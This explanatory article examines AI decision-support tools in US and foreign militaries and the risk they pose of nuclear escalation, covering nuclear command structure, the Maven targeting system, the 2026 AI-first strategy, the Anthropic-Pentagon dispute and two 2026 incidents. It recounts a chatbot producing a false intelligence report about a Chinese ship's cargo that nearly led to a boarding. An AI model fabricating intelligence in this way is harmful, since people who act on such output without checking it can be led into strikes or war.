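# AI in military decision support and the risk of nuclear escalation

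## Nuclear command, missile warning and AI decision support

A military decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or proposes actions, for a person who then decides. Armed forces use these systems to read intelligence, pick targets and plan operations, and many newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI). *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those statements leave open whether AI that only advises can help cause a nuclear war while a person still gives the order.

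This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act before a system's output takes effect. The term does not cover where that person's information comes from. Whether this matters depends on how information reaches a national leader and how long the leader has to question it. The American system is the best documented, although much of it is secret.

### The five functions of nuclear command

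Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that the US system comprises about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The armed services added them over decades, and most also serve conventional forces. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the standard for NC3 as "always/never", meaning that a president's order must always get through and no weapon may ever go off without one.

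American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions, described in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* by the retired Air Force general Shanahan (2025). Force management means assigning, training, supplying and maintaining nuclear forces. Planning means writing and revising the plans for using them. Situation monitoring means collecting, assessing and sharing information about forces, possible targets and events around the world. Decision-making covers the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider nuclear use. Force direction means carrying out the decision, whether by launching weapons, halting an operation or disabling weapons.

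The launch order is part of force direction. Advisory software fits mostly into monitoring, planning and decision-making, which come before the order. Cortino and Murphy point out that the functions overlap in a crisis, when people are under time pressure and trying to reconcile conflicting reports.

### From the sensor to the launch crew

Infrared satellites normally give the first warning of a missile attack by detecting the heat of a rocket's engines within minutes of lift-off. Later in the flight, radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain detect and track the missile. American practice requires two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, to confirm an event before officers treat it as a real threat. The reasoning is that a fault or an optical effect that causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor should not cause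 one in the other.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 nuclear handbook, divides the handling of these signals into four steps. In surveillance, sensors detect and report an event. In correlation, staff combine the sensor reports with one another and with intelligence. In warning, automated displays show the event, and officers confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. Assessment is a judgement of how likely it is that an attack is in progress. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, makes that judgement for North America and decides whether to believe the sensor data.

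Officers and advisers then confer, usually before anyone calls the president. Some of these conferences end because the participants conclude that the warning was false. Otherwise, the president joins an emergency conference in which the defense secretary and the most senior military officers describe the attack and explain the options. *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces*, a Congressional Research Service brief, describes the rest of the sequence. A military aide who is always close by carries a case called the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president picks one or, if time permits, asks Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces, for another. He then proves his identity with codes from a personal card and gives the order. He does not need anyone's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him.

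Strategic Command turns the choice into coded orders for the crews of missile silos, bombers and submarines. If the fixed command posts are destroyed, an aircraft can relay the orders and launch the silo missiles itself.

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes a president and advisers moving back and forth between working out what is happening and working out what to do. It disputes accounts that present a decision about nuclear use as a fixed sequence ending in launch, and treats launch as one possible result rather than the default.

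### How long a president has

A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine nearer the coast might take half as long. If the president wants to fire before the first warheads land, everything from detection to launch has to fit into that time. The Congressional Research Service reports that, after allowing for the mechanical and administrative steps, some analysts think the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have at most 10 minutes. The two figures are probably not independent, since Blair was prominent among those analysts.

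The president would have even less time to decide if the missile came from a submarine. If the other steps take about twenty minutes, as the estimate for a Russian land-based missile implies, a missile with a fifteen-minute flight would land before the president had any time to decide, unless staff cut those steps short. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan also face short flight times. Better sensors would help little because the missile's flight time limits the warning. Chambers and colleagues estimate that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes.

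The ten-minute limit applies only to launch under attack, which means firing after warning of an incoming strike but before it lands. The option exists mainly because missiles in silos cannot be moved out of the way of an attack, but sensors can detect the attack and the command system is fast enough to fire the missiles in time. Submarines on patrol form the core of the American second-strike force, the weapons that planners expect to survive an attack and be able to answer it. Bombers can leave their bases if warning comes early enough. A president can therefore "ride out" an attack, with terrible losses, and still retaliate. Successive administrations have kept launch under attack available, but their policy has been not to rely on it.

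Critics want to give up the option of a prompt launch. They point to the false warnings of the Cold War and argue that without this option a president would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that a president is already free to wait, that no president is likely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that the possibility of a prompt launch makes a surprise attack harder to plan. Chambers and colleagues side with the defenders. They expect strong pressure to fire the silo missiles only if Russia attempted a massive strike on US nuclear forces that seemed likely to succeed, which they consider the least likely of the cases they examine. But they add that a president who fears being killed or losing contact with the forces may feel pressed to act even though the submarines are safe. Their conclusions are expert judgements based on 33 interviews, a workshop and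 two table-top exercises, and they call many of them subjective.

In the extreme case that the same study rates most likely, an adversary uses a nuclear weapon in a regional war and the president has hours or days, rather than ten minutes, to decide on a reply. People have time to check the information they receive, but they also receive much more of it, and a good deal comes from intelligence reports and field commanders rather than the missile-warning system.

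### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and SIPRI follows the usual division into three kinds. Deliberate escalation is intended. For example, a government that believes a nuclear attack is imminent may strike the opponent's nuclear forces first. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts intentionally but crosses a threshold it did not recognise. It might bomb a command post in a conventional war without realising that the other side also uses the post to control its nuclear weapons. Such overlaps are common. The United States, for instance, uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and conventional attacks. Accidental escalation results from a mistaken or unauthorised act, such as a launch in response to a false alarm from a faulty warning system.

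The last example shows that the boundaries are loose, since a president who responds to a false alarm gives the order deliberately but does not intend to start a war. A deliberate first strike can also result from bad information, if the attack that seemed imminent was never coming. In all three cases, a person may have been in the loop throughout.

### Three kinds of AI

People use "AI" for systems that work in quite different ways, which affects the errors these systems make and how likely someone is to catch those errors.

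| Kind | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based automation | Sensor readings and other data in a fixed format | An alert, a calculated track or a formatted message, according to rules that people wrote beforehand |
| Trained classifier | An image, a radar return or another signal | A label, such as "missile launcher", usually with a score for how well the input fits it |
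| Large language model | Text, and in many current models images | Text: an answer, a summary or a proposed course of action |

Nuclear warning has relied on rule-based automation for decades. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes software that raises an alert when a heat signature or trajectory passes a preset threshold. Other programs calculate where and when each incoming weapon will land, and compose the launch message once a person has decided to launch. None of these programs makes that decision. Their great advantage is that the same input always gives the same result, so an engineer can trace a mistake to the rule or reading that produced it. The warning software can still raise false alarms, because something harmless can also cross a threshold.

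Classifiers and language models are both neural networks, which learn patterns from examples instead of following written rules. They can therefore handle material that nobody could write rules for, such as a blurred photograph of vehicles under trees. But Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, notes that it is hard to establish why a network gave a particular answer, and that there is very little data from real nuclear crises to train one on. A network trained on peacetime or other kinds of crisis may misread the signals of a nuclear one. Language models pose a further difficulty because their output reads like the work of a competent staff officer whether or not it is correct.

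It is uncertain how far trained models have entered NC3 itself. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that this was already under way, citing agreements between AI companies and the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Those agreements cover research and model testing, so they are weak evidence about warning systems. Stronger evidence comes from the public statements of General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who told Congress in 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making, under human authority. Dumbacher's plausible middle position, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, is that most current American upgrades replace analogue equipment with digital and need no machine learning, and that the likely exceptions are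 planning, merging intelligence data and early warning. All of these uses come before a launch order, as do the changes that Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects advances in AI to bring to how warning systems process, verify and present information.

### Controlling the order and controlling the information

The launch order has strong safeguards. Only the president can give it, his codes prove his identity, and electronic locks on the weapons block unauthorised use. These measures check who gave the order and whether it is genuine, but not whether the beliefs behind it are true, so a genuine order from a misinformed president would pass them all.

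Suppose a classifier labels a convoy in a satellite image as mobile missile launchers, with a score of 60 per cent. A language model drafts a summary of the day's reports and leaves out the score. An analyst approves the summary, a general repeats it in a conference, and the president hears that enemy missiles have left their bases. By then, three people have handled the claim without looking at the image. The rule about two kinds of sensor does not apply, because it covers signals of an incoming attack and this is an intelligence report. The broader American wording of 2022 calls for a person in all actions "critical to informing" the president's decision, but it does not specify what that person must be able to check.

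Dumbacher sees inaccurate information entering intelligence or command systems as the key risk that AI brings to nuclear weapons. Shanahan extends the concern to software with no formal connection to nuclear forces, including the image-recognition models of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and language models that staff use to analyse a mission. Their output can end up in the assessments that leaders rely on, and the leaders may not know that AI was involved.

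Presidents received bad intelligence long before AI, and Shanahan grants that some of the effects may differ little from those of earlier times. He worries about errors compounding when several models pass their output to one another and people under stress trust the result too readily. SIPRI treats it as an open question whether AI creates new nuclear risks or aggravates old ones. Showing that AI had contributed to a nuclear war would require evidence that a faulty output survived every check between the sensor and the president, and then led him to give an order he would not otherwise have given.

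## Where armed forces use AI today

Armed forces use AI mostly for work that is several steps away from a nuclear launch. The main uses, from farthest to nearest, are logistics, intelligence analysis, conventional targeting, operational planning, missile warning and nuclear planning. Public evidence is generally scarcer for the uses nearer to a launch, and most of it concerns the United States. More distant uses can still influence a launch decision, since a president also relies on intelligence reports.

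### Logistics and intelligence analysis

In logistics, software forecasts which parts will fail and where supplies should go. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop where 30 officials, academics and other specialists discussed AI in NC3. They saw little risk in using it for maintenance, even of nuclear forces, and thought it might make the weapons safer. A bad forecast may ground an aircraft, but someone usually has time to notice the error, and it does not lead anyone to think an attack is coming. It is unclear which nuclear units already use such software.

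Intelligence analysis matters more in a crisis, and there is good evidence that armed forces use AI for it. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that the Pentagon has used AI in recent operations, most notably to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nobody disputes that American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, and it is not publicly known which assessments contain a model's output or how far up the chain of command they go.

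### The Maven Smart System, from sensor to strike

The best-known military use of AI is conventional targeting. The US military's main software for this is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir and named after Project Maven.

The targeting process starts with data from sensors such as satellites and drones. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes Maven as a platform that fuses these data to detect objects in real time. Trained classifiers label objects in the imagery, such as a vehicle or a missile launcher. A detected launcher is not yet a target, since it may be a decoy or may have moved since the satellite passed. Target nomination then combines the detection with other intelligence about the object into a proposal to attack it. An officer with the authority to order a strike approves or rejects the proposal. If the officer approves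 it, a unit carries out the strike.

By the time an officer, the human in the loop, gives approval, software has already helped decide which objects the officer looks at and what information comes with them.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war that began in 2003. It also reports that the time needed to target accurately fell by a factor of 100. The two figures may describe the same saving in labour, since 2,000 is 100 times 20. Comparable performance also does not necessarily mean that the smaller team made as few mistakes.

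A smaller team has less time for each decision. Twenty people working a 12-hour shift have 240 working hours between them. If 500 nominations arrive during the shift, each can get less than half an hour of one person's attention to cover the imagery, the location and the risk to people nearby. The software does not add time by itself, but a commander can slow the flow or add staff, and some targets need little study because analysts examined them before the war.

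Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues write that information reached senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take. They consider such software a key part of how US forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period. Both points rest on one journalist's reporting. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, also describes Maven as suggesting targets for air strikes in that war. Neither account separates Maven's contribution from that of the available aircraft, missiles and pre-existing target lists. It would also help to know how often officers rejected Maven's suggestions, although a rate close to zero could mean either that the suggestions were excellent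 or that officers were barely checking them.

Maven has spread well beyond targeting. In 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five of its major commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and a month later the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands. Many of these users do not pick targets, since the system now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Having everyone on one system makes it easier to correct an error for all of them at once, but it also makes it less likely that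 a second system, working from different data, will expose the error.

Other armies have comparable tools. Kahn and colleagues list Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which helped generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, and Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine reports from battlefield sensors and offer recommendations.

### Language models and operational planning

Language models reached classified American networks through companies that were already there. Amazon had been building secure computing systems for the intelligence agencies since 2013, and in 2023 and 2024 it invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Palantir then joined the two companies in offering Claude on systems that military and spy agencies used, according to a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026).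 The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. That July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic says that the military has used its models to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) gives a more specific but less certain account of their use in Iran. Citing anonymous sources, it reports that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios. The command declined to discuss specific systems. Scharre and Depp support the general claim about planning, but there is no public evidence that Claude's output changed a particular plan or put a particular target on a list.

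Planning is in one respect closer to nuclear use than targeting is, because a plan depends on a prediction of how the enemy will respond to a whole series of attacks, while a target nomination concerns one object. If a model that helps write the plan gets that prediction wrong, officers can check every target correctly and still carry out a campaign that the enemy mistakes for the start of a larger attack.

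### The acceleration strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". The strategy starts seven projects. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Another project, GenAI.mil, is to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models at all levels of classification.

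Most of the strategy is about speed. It directs officials to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release and to make this speed a primary criterion when choosing suppliers. It lists testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers" and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what its makers and users intend.

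The argument for adopting new models quickly is that an opponent with better software could see and act sooner, and that staff with outdated models would make worse decisions. This is reasonable for logistics and much of intelligence. It is weaker where errors are rare but severe, because a short trial is unlikely to reveal them. According to the August 2026 New York Times article, a defence official said that the Pentagon had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Four days is little time to learn how a model behaves on military tasks, unless the testing began earlier. However, the California court found that cloud providers and the Pentagon evaluated each new version of Claude before anyone could use it in operations.

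The unclassified strategy does not mention nuclear weapons. One of its seven projects, Project Grant, is meant to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results", a description too vague to show what the project involves. Classified annexes contain further initiatives. The strategy is therefore firm evidence of a push for AI in conventional planning and targeting, but it provides almost no evidence about NC3.

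### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The strategy also required officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, so that a supplier could not forbid anything the law allows. The Pentagon had been asking Anthropic for this since the autumn of 2025. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still barred Claude from carrying out lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. Hegseth maintained that no supplier should have a veto over military operations.

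The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about how missile defence figured in their dispute. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December 2025. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them. People familiar with the administration say Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. The company calls this "patently false" and says every contract it proposed would have allowed missile defence. The Washington Post reports that the question was about an intercontinental ballistic missile and that the meeting took place in January.

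Michael later told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. No available transcript establishes what Amodei said. Michael has also linked the dispute to Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. The question was about shooting down incoming missiles, and nobody has reported that the Pentagon asked to use Claude to launch nuclear weapons.

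On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the law created for possible sabotage by adversaries. A California court ruled in August that these measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's action under a different statute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI during a war. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider.

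Pentagon officials say they have removed Anthropic's Claude from Maven, and almost completely from other military systems, and replaced it with other companies' models. In August 2026, ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The National Security Agency still uses Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally to look for weaknesses in computer networks.

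Anthropic's two limits would still have allowed Claude to be used in decision support. The company's policy already allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to Claude's use in an operation that one of his executives had asked about. Even if Anthropic had won every point, a language model could still have summarised the reports that a commander or a president reads in a crisis. Both sides accepted that a person could act on a machine's advice, and their dispute was about machines acting without a person.

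### Missile warning and nuclear planning

The 2025 workshop of the Federation of American Scientists concluded that some American NC3 systems already used AI, mainly for early warning and signals processing. The significance of this finding depends on the definition of AI. The workshop summary counts "classic AI", meaning rule-based automation, such as software that merges warning data from several command centres. By that definition, missile warning has used AI for decades. A background paper for the same workshop uses "AI" only for systems that learn from data. It too states that the US military has used narrow AI tools for years in signals intelligence and early warning, both inside and outside NC3, but it does not name any.

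Trained models probably help process some missile-warning signals, but it is not known whether language models are used there. Different definitions may also explain part of Shanahan's disagreement with Saltini and colleagues over whether AI is entering NC3.

Participants ranked early warning among the low-stakes uses, even though a president would rely on it to learn of an attack. The ranking makes more sense for rule-based programs, and participants grew more concerned when they considered generative AI, which produces new text or images. They put planning, targeting and decision support in the higher-risk group, partly because real data is scarce. A model that helps to write nuclear war plans would need accurate information about an adversary's forces and likely behaviour, but much of what planners have is theory.

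The public evidence is also weakest for nuclear planning. General Cotton's statements to Congress do not show which AI tools Strategic Command has adopted. According to the California court order, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, told its teams after Trump's ban to pause any work that used Anthropic's models, so some of its work evidently used them. However, the agency does not run NC3, and its warhead research is far removed from decisions about launching weapons.

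Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They mention one nuclear application that was still moving ahead, AI for the cybersecurity of NC3. Workshop participants said that much of the American NC3 system was too old to run modern AI, and that the people who work on it are unwilling to take risks with it.

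The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, expresses more concern. It argues that AI is beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise, a term it uses broadly to include intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and the wider information that leaders receive. On that definition the two assessments are compatible, because the Pentagon can give nuclear AI a low priority while adding AI widely to its conventional systems, some of which supply information for nuclear decisions. The workshop participants also raised the possibility that, because conventional and nuclear forces share parts of their command systems, a model the military adopted for conventional work could end up serving a nuclear purpose that nobody had assessed. They knew of no American procedure or measure for judging proposals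 to add AI to NC3.

### China, Russia and the other nuclear-armed states

Kahn and colleagues report that China and Russia, like the United States, are experimenting with AI decision support in their command structures to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. These experiments concern conventional war, and the evidence about nuclear command is mostly inference.

The China specialists at the 2025 workshop described a military moving towards what it calls intelligent warfare, with AI throughout its forces and a more centralised command. They thought the structure of China's nuclear forces might give it a motive to use AI in NC3, but could point to little public information. Chinese opinion on military AI is divided, and President Xi Jinping, who has concentrated power in his own hands, would have to be willing to trust a machine's judgement. None of this establishes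 that China has put trained models into its missile warning or nuclear planning.

Even less is public about AI in Russia's nuclear command. The most often cited system, Perimeter, was designed during the Cold War to get launch orders through after an attack on the leadership, and it does not show that Russia uses modern AI. Russia is the only one of the five long-established nuclear powers not to have joined a political statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which makes its intentions less clear but is not evidence of a particular system.

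Public evidence supports no firm conclusion about AI in the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems of Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Israel uses AI targeting software intensively in conventional war, but this reveals nothing about its nuclear forces.

According to the workshop's China specialists, Beijing and Washington each assume that the other is pursuing nuclear uses of AI that would put its own side at a disadvantage. Participants feared that secrecy would lead governments to assume the worst, for example that an opponent had set its warning sensors to trigger a launch automatically. A government that believed this might act on it in a crisis even if the belief were false.

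## False and outdated intelligence in the 2026 Iran war

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with the help of a chatbot. On the first day of the war, American missiles had hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab, which a military database still listed as a naval facility. People made both decisions, and neither involved American nuclear forces. But in a nuclear crisis, a president would depend on intelligence from similar analysts, databases and software.

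### The report about a Chinese ship

The ship incident became public on 18 September, when CNN published Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells it in detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees American special forces, gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest that came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and produced a wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

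US forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report. They learned that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the military called off the operation.

This account rests entirely on anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's text at length and shows how many sources made each claim. Four sources described the plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said aircraft were already in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The plan to intercept is therefore better supported than the claim about war, which is one person's opinion about how China would have reacted.

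CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN's story does not give the destination either. Without knowing the cargo, an outsider cannot tell whether the chatbot invented a component that was not in the data or overstated the significance of a real item that also has civilian uses.

It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The classified material suggests a government system, although the analyst could have pasted it into another tool. The distinction may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily much different from commercial products.

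Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that the CNN story does not explain how officials caught the error. This is the most important gap, because a routine check would probably stop the next such operation too, but if officials caught the error only because one officer happened to be suspicious, the next one might get through.

The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN's questions. Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, full access to investigate both this case and the Minab strike. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they also wanted to know whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures. They were particularly concerned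 that AI errors in intelligence might prompt an attack on "a nuclear-armed adversary". Their letter refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning a statement made up by a model, but it cites public reports and so does not independently confirm CNN's story. Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, may know more than the letter contains.

### The strike on the school in Minab

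Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds on 28 February 2026, when American databases still listed the site as military. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, opposite a naval base that was probably the intended target. Walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

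At least one American analyst had noticed the change, according to press reports that 25 senators relayed in a July letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). In 2019 the analyst recorded that the naval facility seemed to have become a school, but the digital tool they used was not connected to the database from which the military develops targets. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a system built in the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

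Counts of the dead differ. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 in March, and the senators' letter reported at least 175 in July. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives a figure of 156, including 120 children. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead.

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary inquiry had pointed to an American missile. That inquiry found that Central Command had used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a person quoted in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. Investigators reportedly submitted their report in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the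 head of Central Command, as saying in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, so outsiders know them only through officials who spoke to reporters.

### How far AI explains the strike

Erfan writes that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts, though the stronger claim in the headline is that the Pentagon blames AI for it. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. With Maven, staff built and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was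 at fault.

Other officials blame people for the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that the military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound in Minab was a fixed site that planners already knew about. It adds that, according to Reuters, even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But none of these accounts establishes that a model proposed the Minab compound, which had already been misclassified for years.

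The accounts also conflict over whether staff were warned. The senators' letter mentions an allegation that the system contained warnings about old target intelligence and that people ignored them for "expediency". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Maven failed to flag the problem, unless the warnings were in a different system or were too general to single out Minab. The remedy depends on which account is right, because better software might supply a missing warning but would do little for staff who already had one and felt they had no time to act on it.

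Several human checks were weak or absent. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, according to Bloomberg's investigation, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the strike. American doctrine provides for target vetting, an optional check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out. Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism.

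If the database entry had been correct, the school would probably not have been on the target list, however fast the staff worked. The entry would still have been wrong without Maven, and human reviewers had already left it uncorrected for years. A slower campaign might have given someone time to look at a recent image, and a larger civilian-harm team might have made that person's job more than a formality. The school therefore became a target mostly because of bad data and stayed on the list mostly because checks were missing. AI probably contributed by raising the pace and by leading some staff to expect a check that Palantir says was not its responsibility.

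After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also uses more open-source material and has tightened its procedures for refreshing old targets. These changes suggest that software could have helped to prevent the strike, though they do not establish that the earlier software caused it.

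Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so an error it flags stays there until a person changes the entry. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence could lead to another such strike. The military does not appear to have published figures on how many errors the new checks catch or how often they flag valid targets by mistake. If too many flags are mistaken, staff could start to dismiss them.

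### How an error travels

The two cases began with different kinds of error. The report on the ship contained a new false statement, which the chatbot may have fabricated. The Minab entry had once been correct, but nobody had updated it. In both cases, the people who acted on the information did not see what would have cast doubt on it. This loss of sourcing is a separate failure that can make either kind of error harder to catch.

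| Failure | What goes wrong | A check that can catch it | A check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated statement | A model asserts something that its source material does not support | Comparing the statement with the original material | Judging whether it is plausible and well written |
| Stale data | A record was once correct, but the world has changed | Looking at the date and at newer evidence | Comparing the statement with the same old record |
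| Lost sourcing | A claim circulates without its origin or the doubts about it | Tracing each copy back to its first source | Counting how many reports agree |

Requiring a model to cite the record behind each statement is a common safeguard against fabrication. It might have helped with the ship, if the cited record was the manifest and someone read it. It would not have helped with Minab, because even an accurate citation would have led to a database entry that listed the school as a naval facility.

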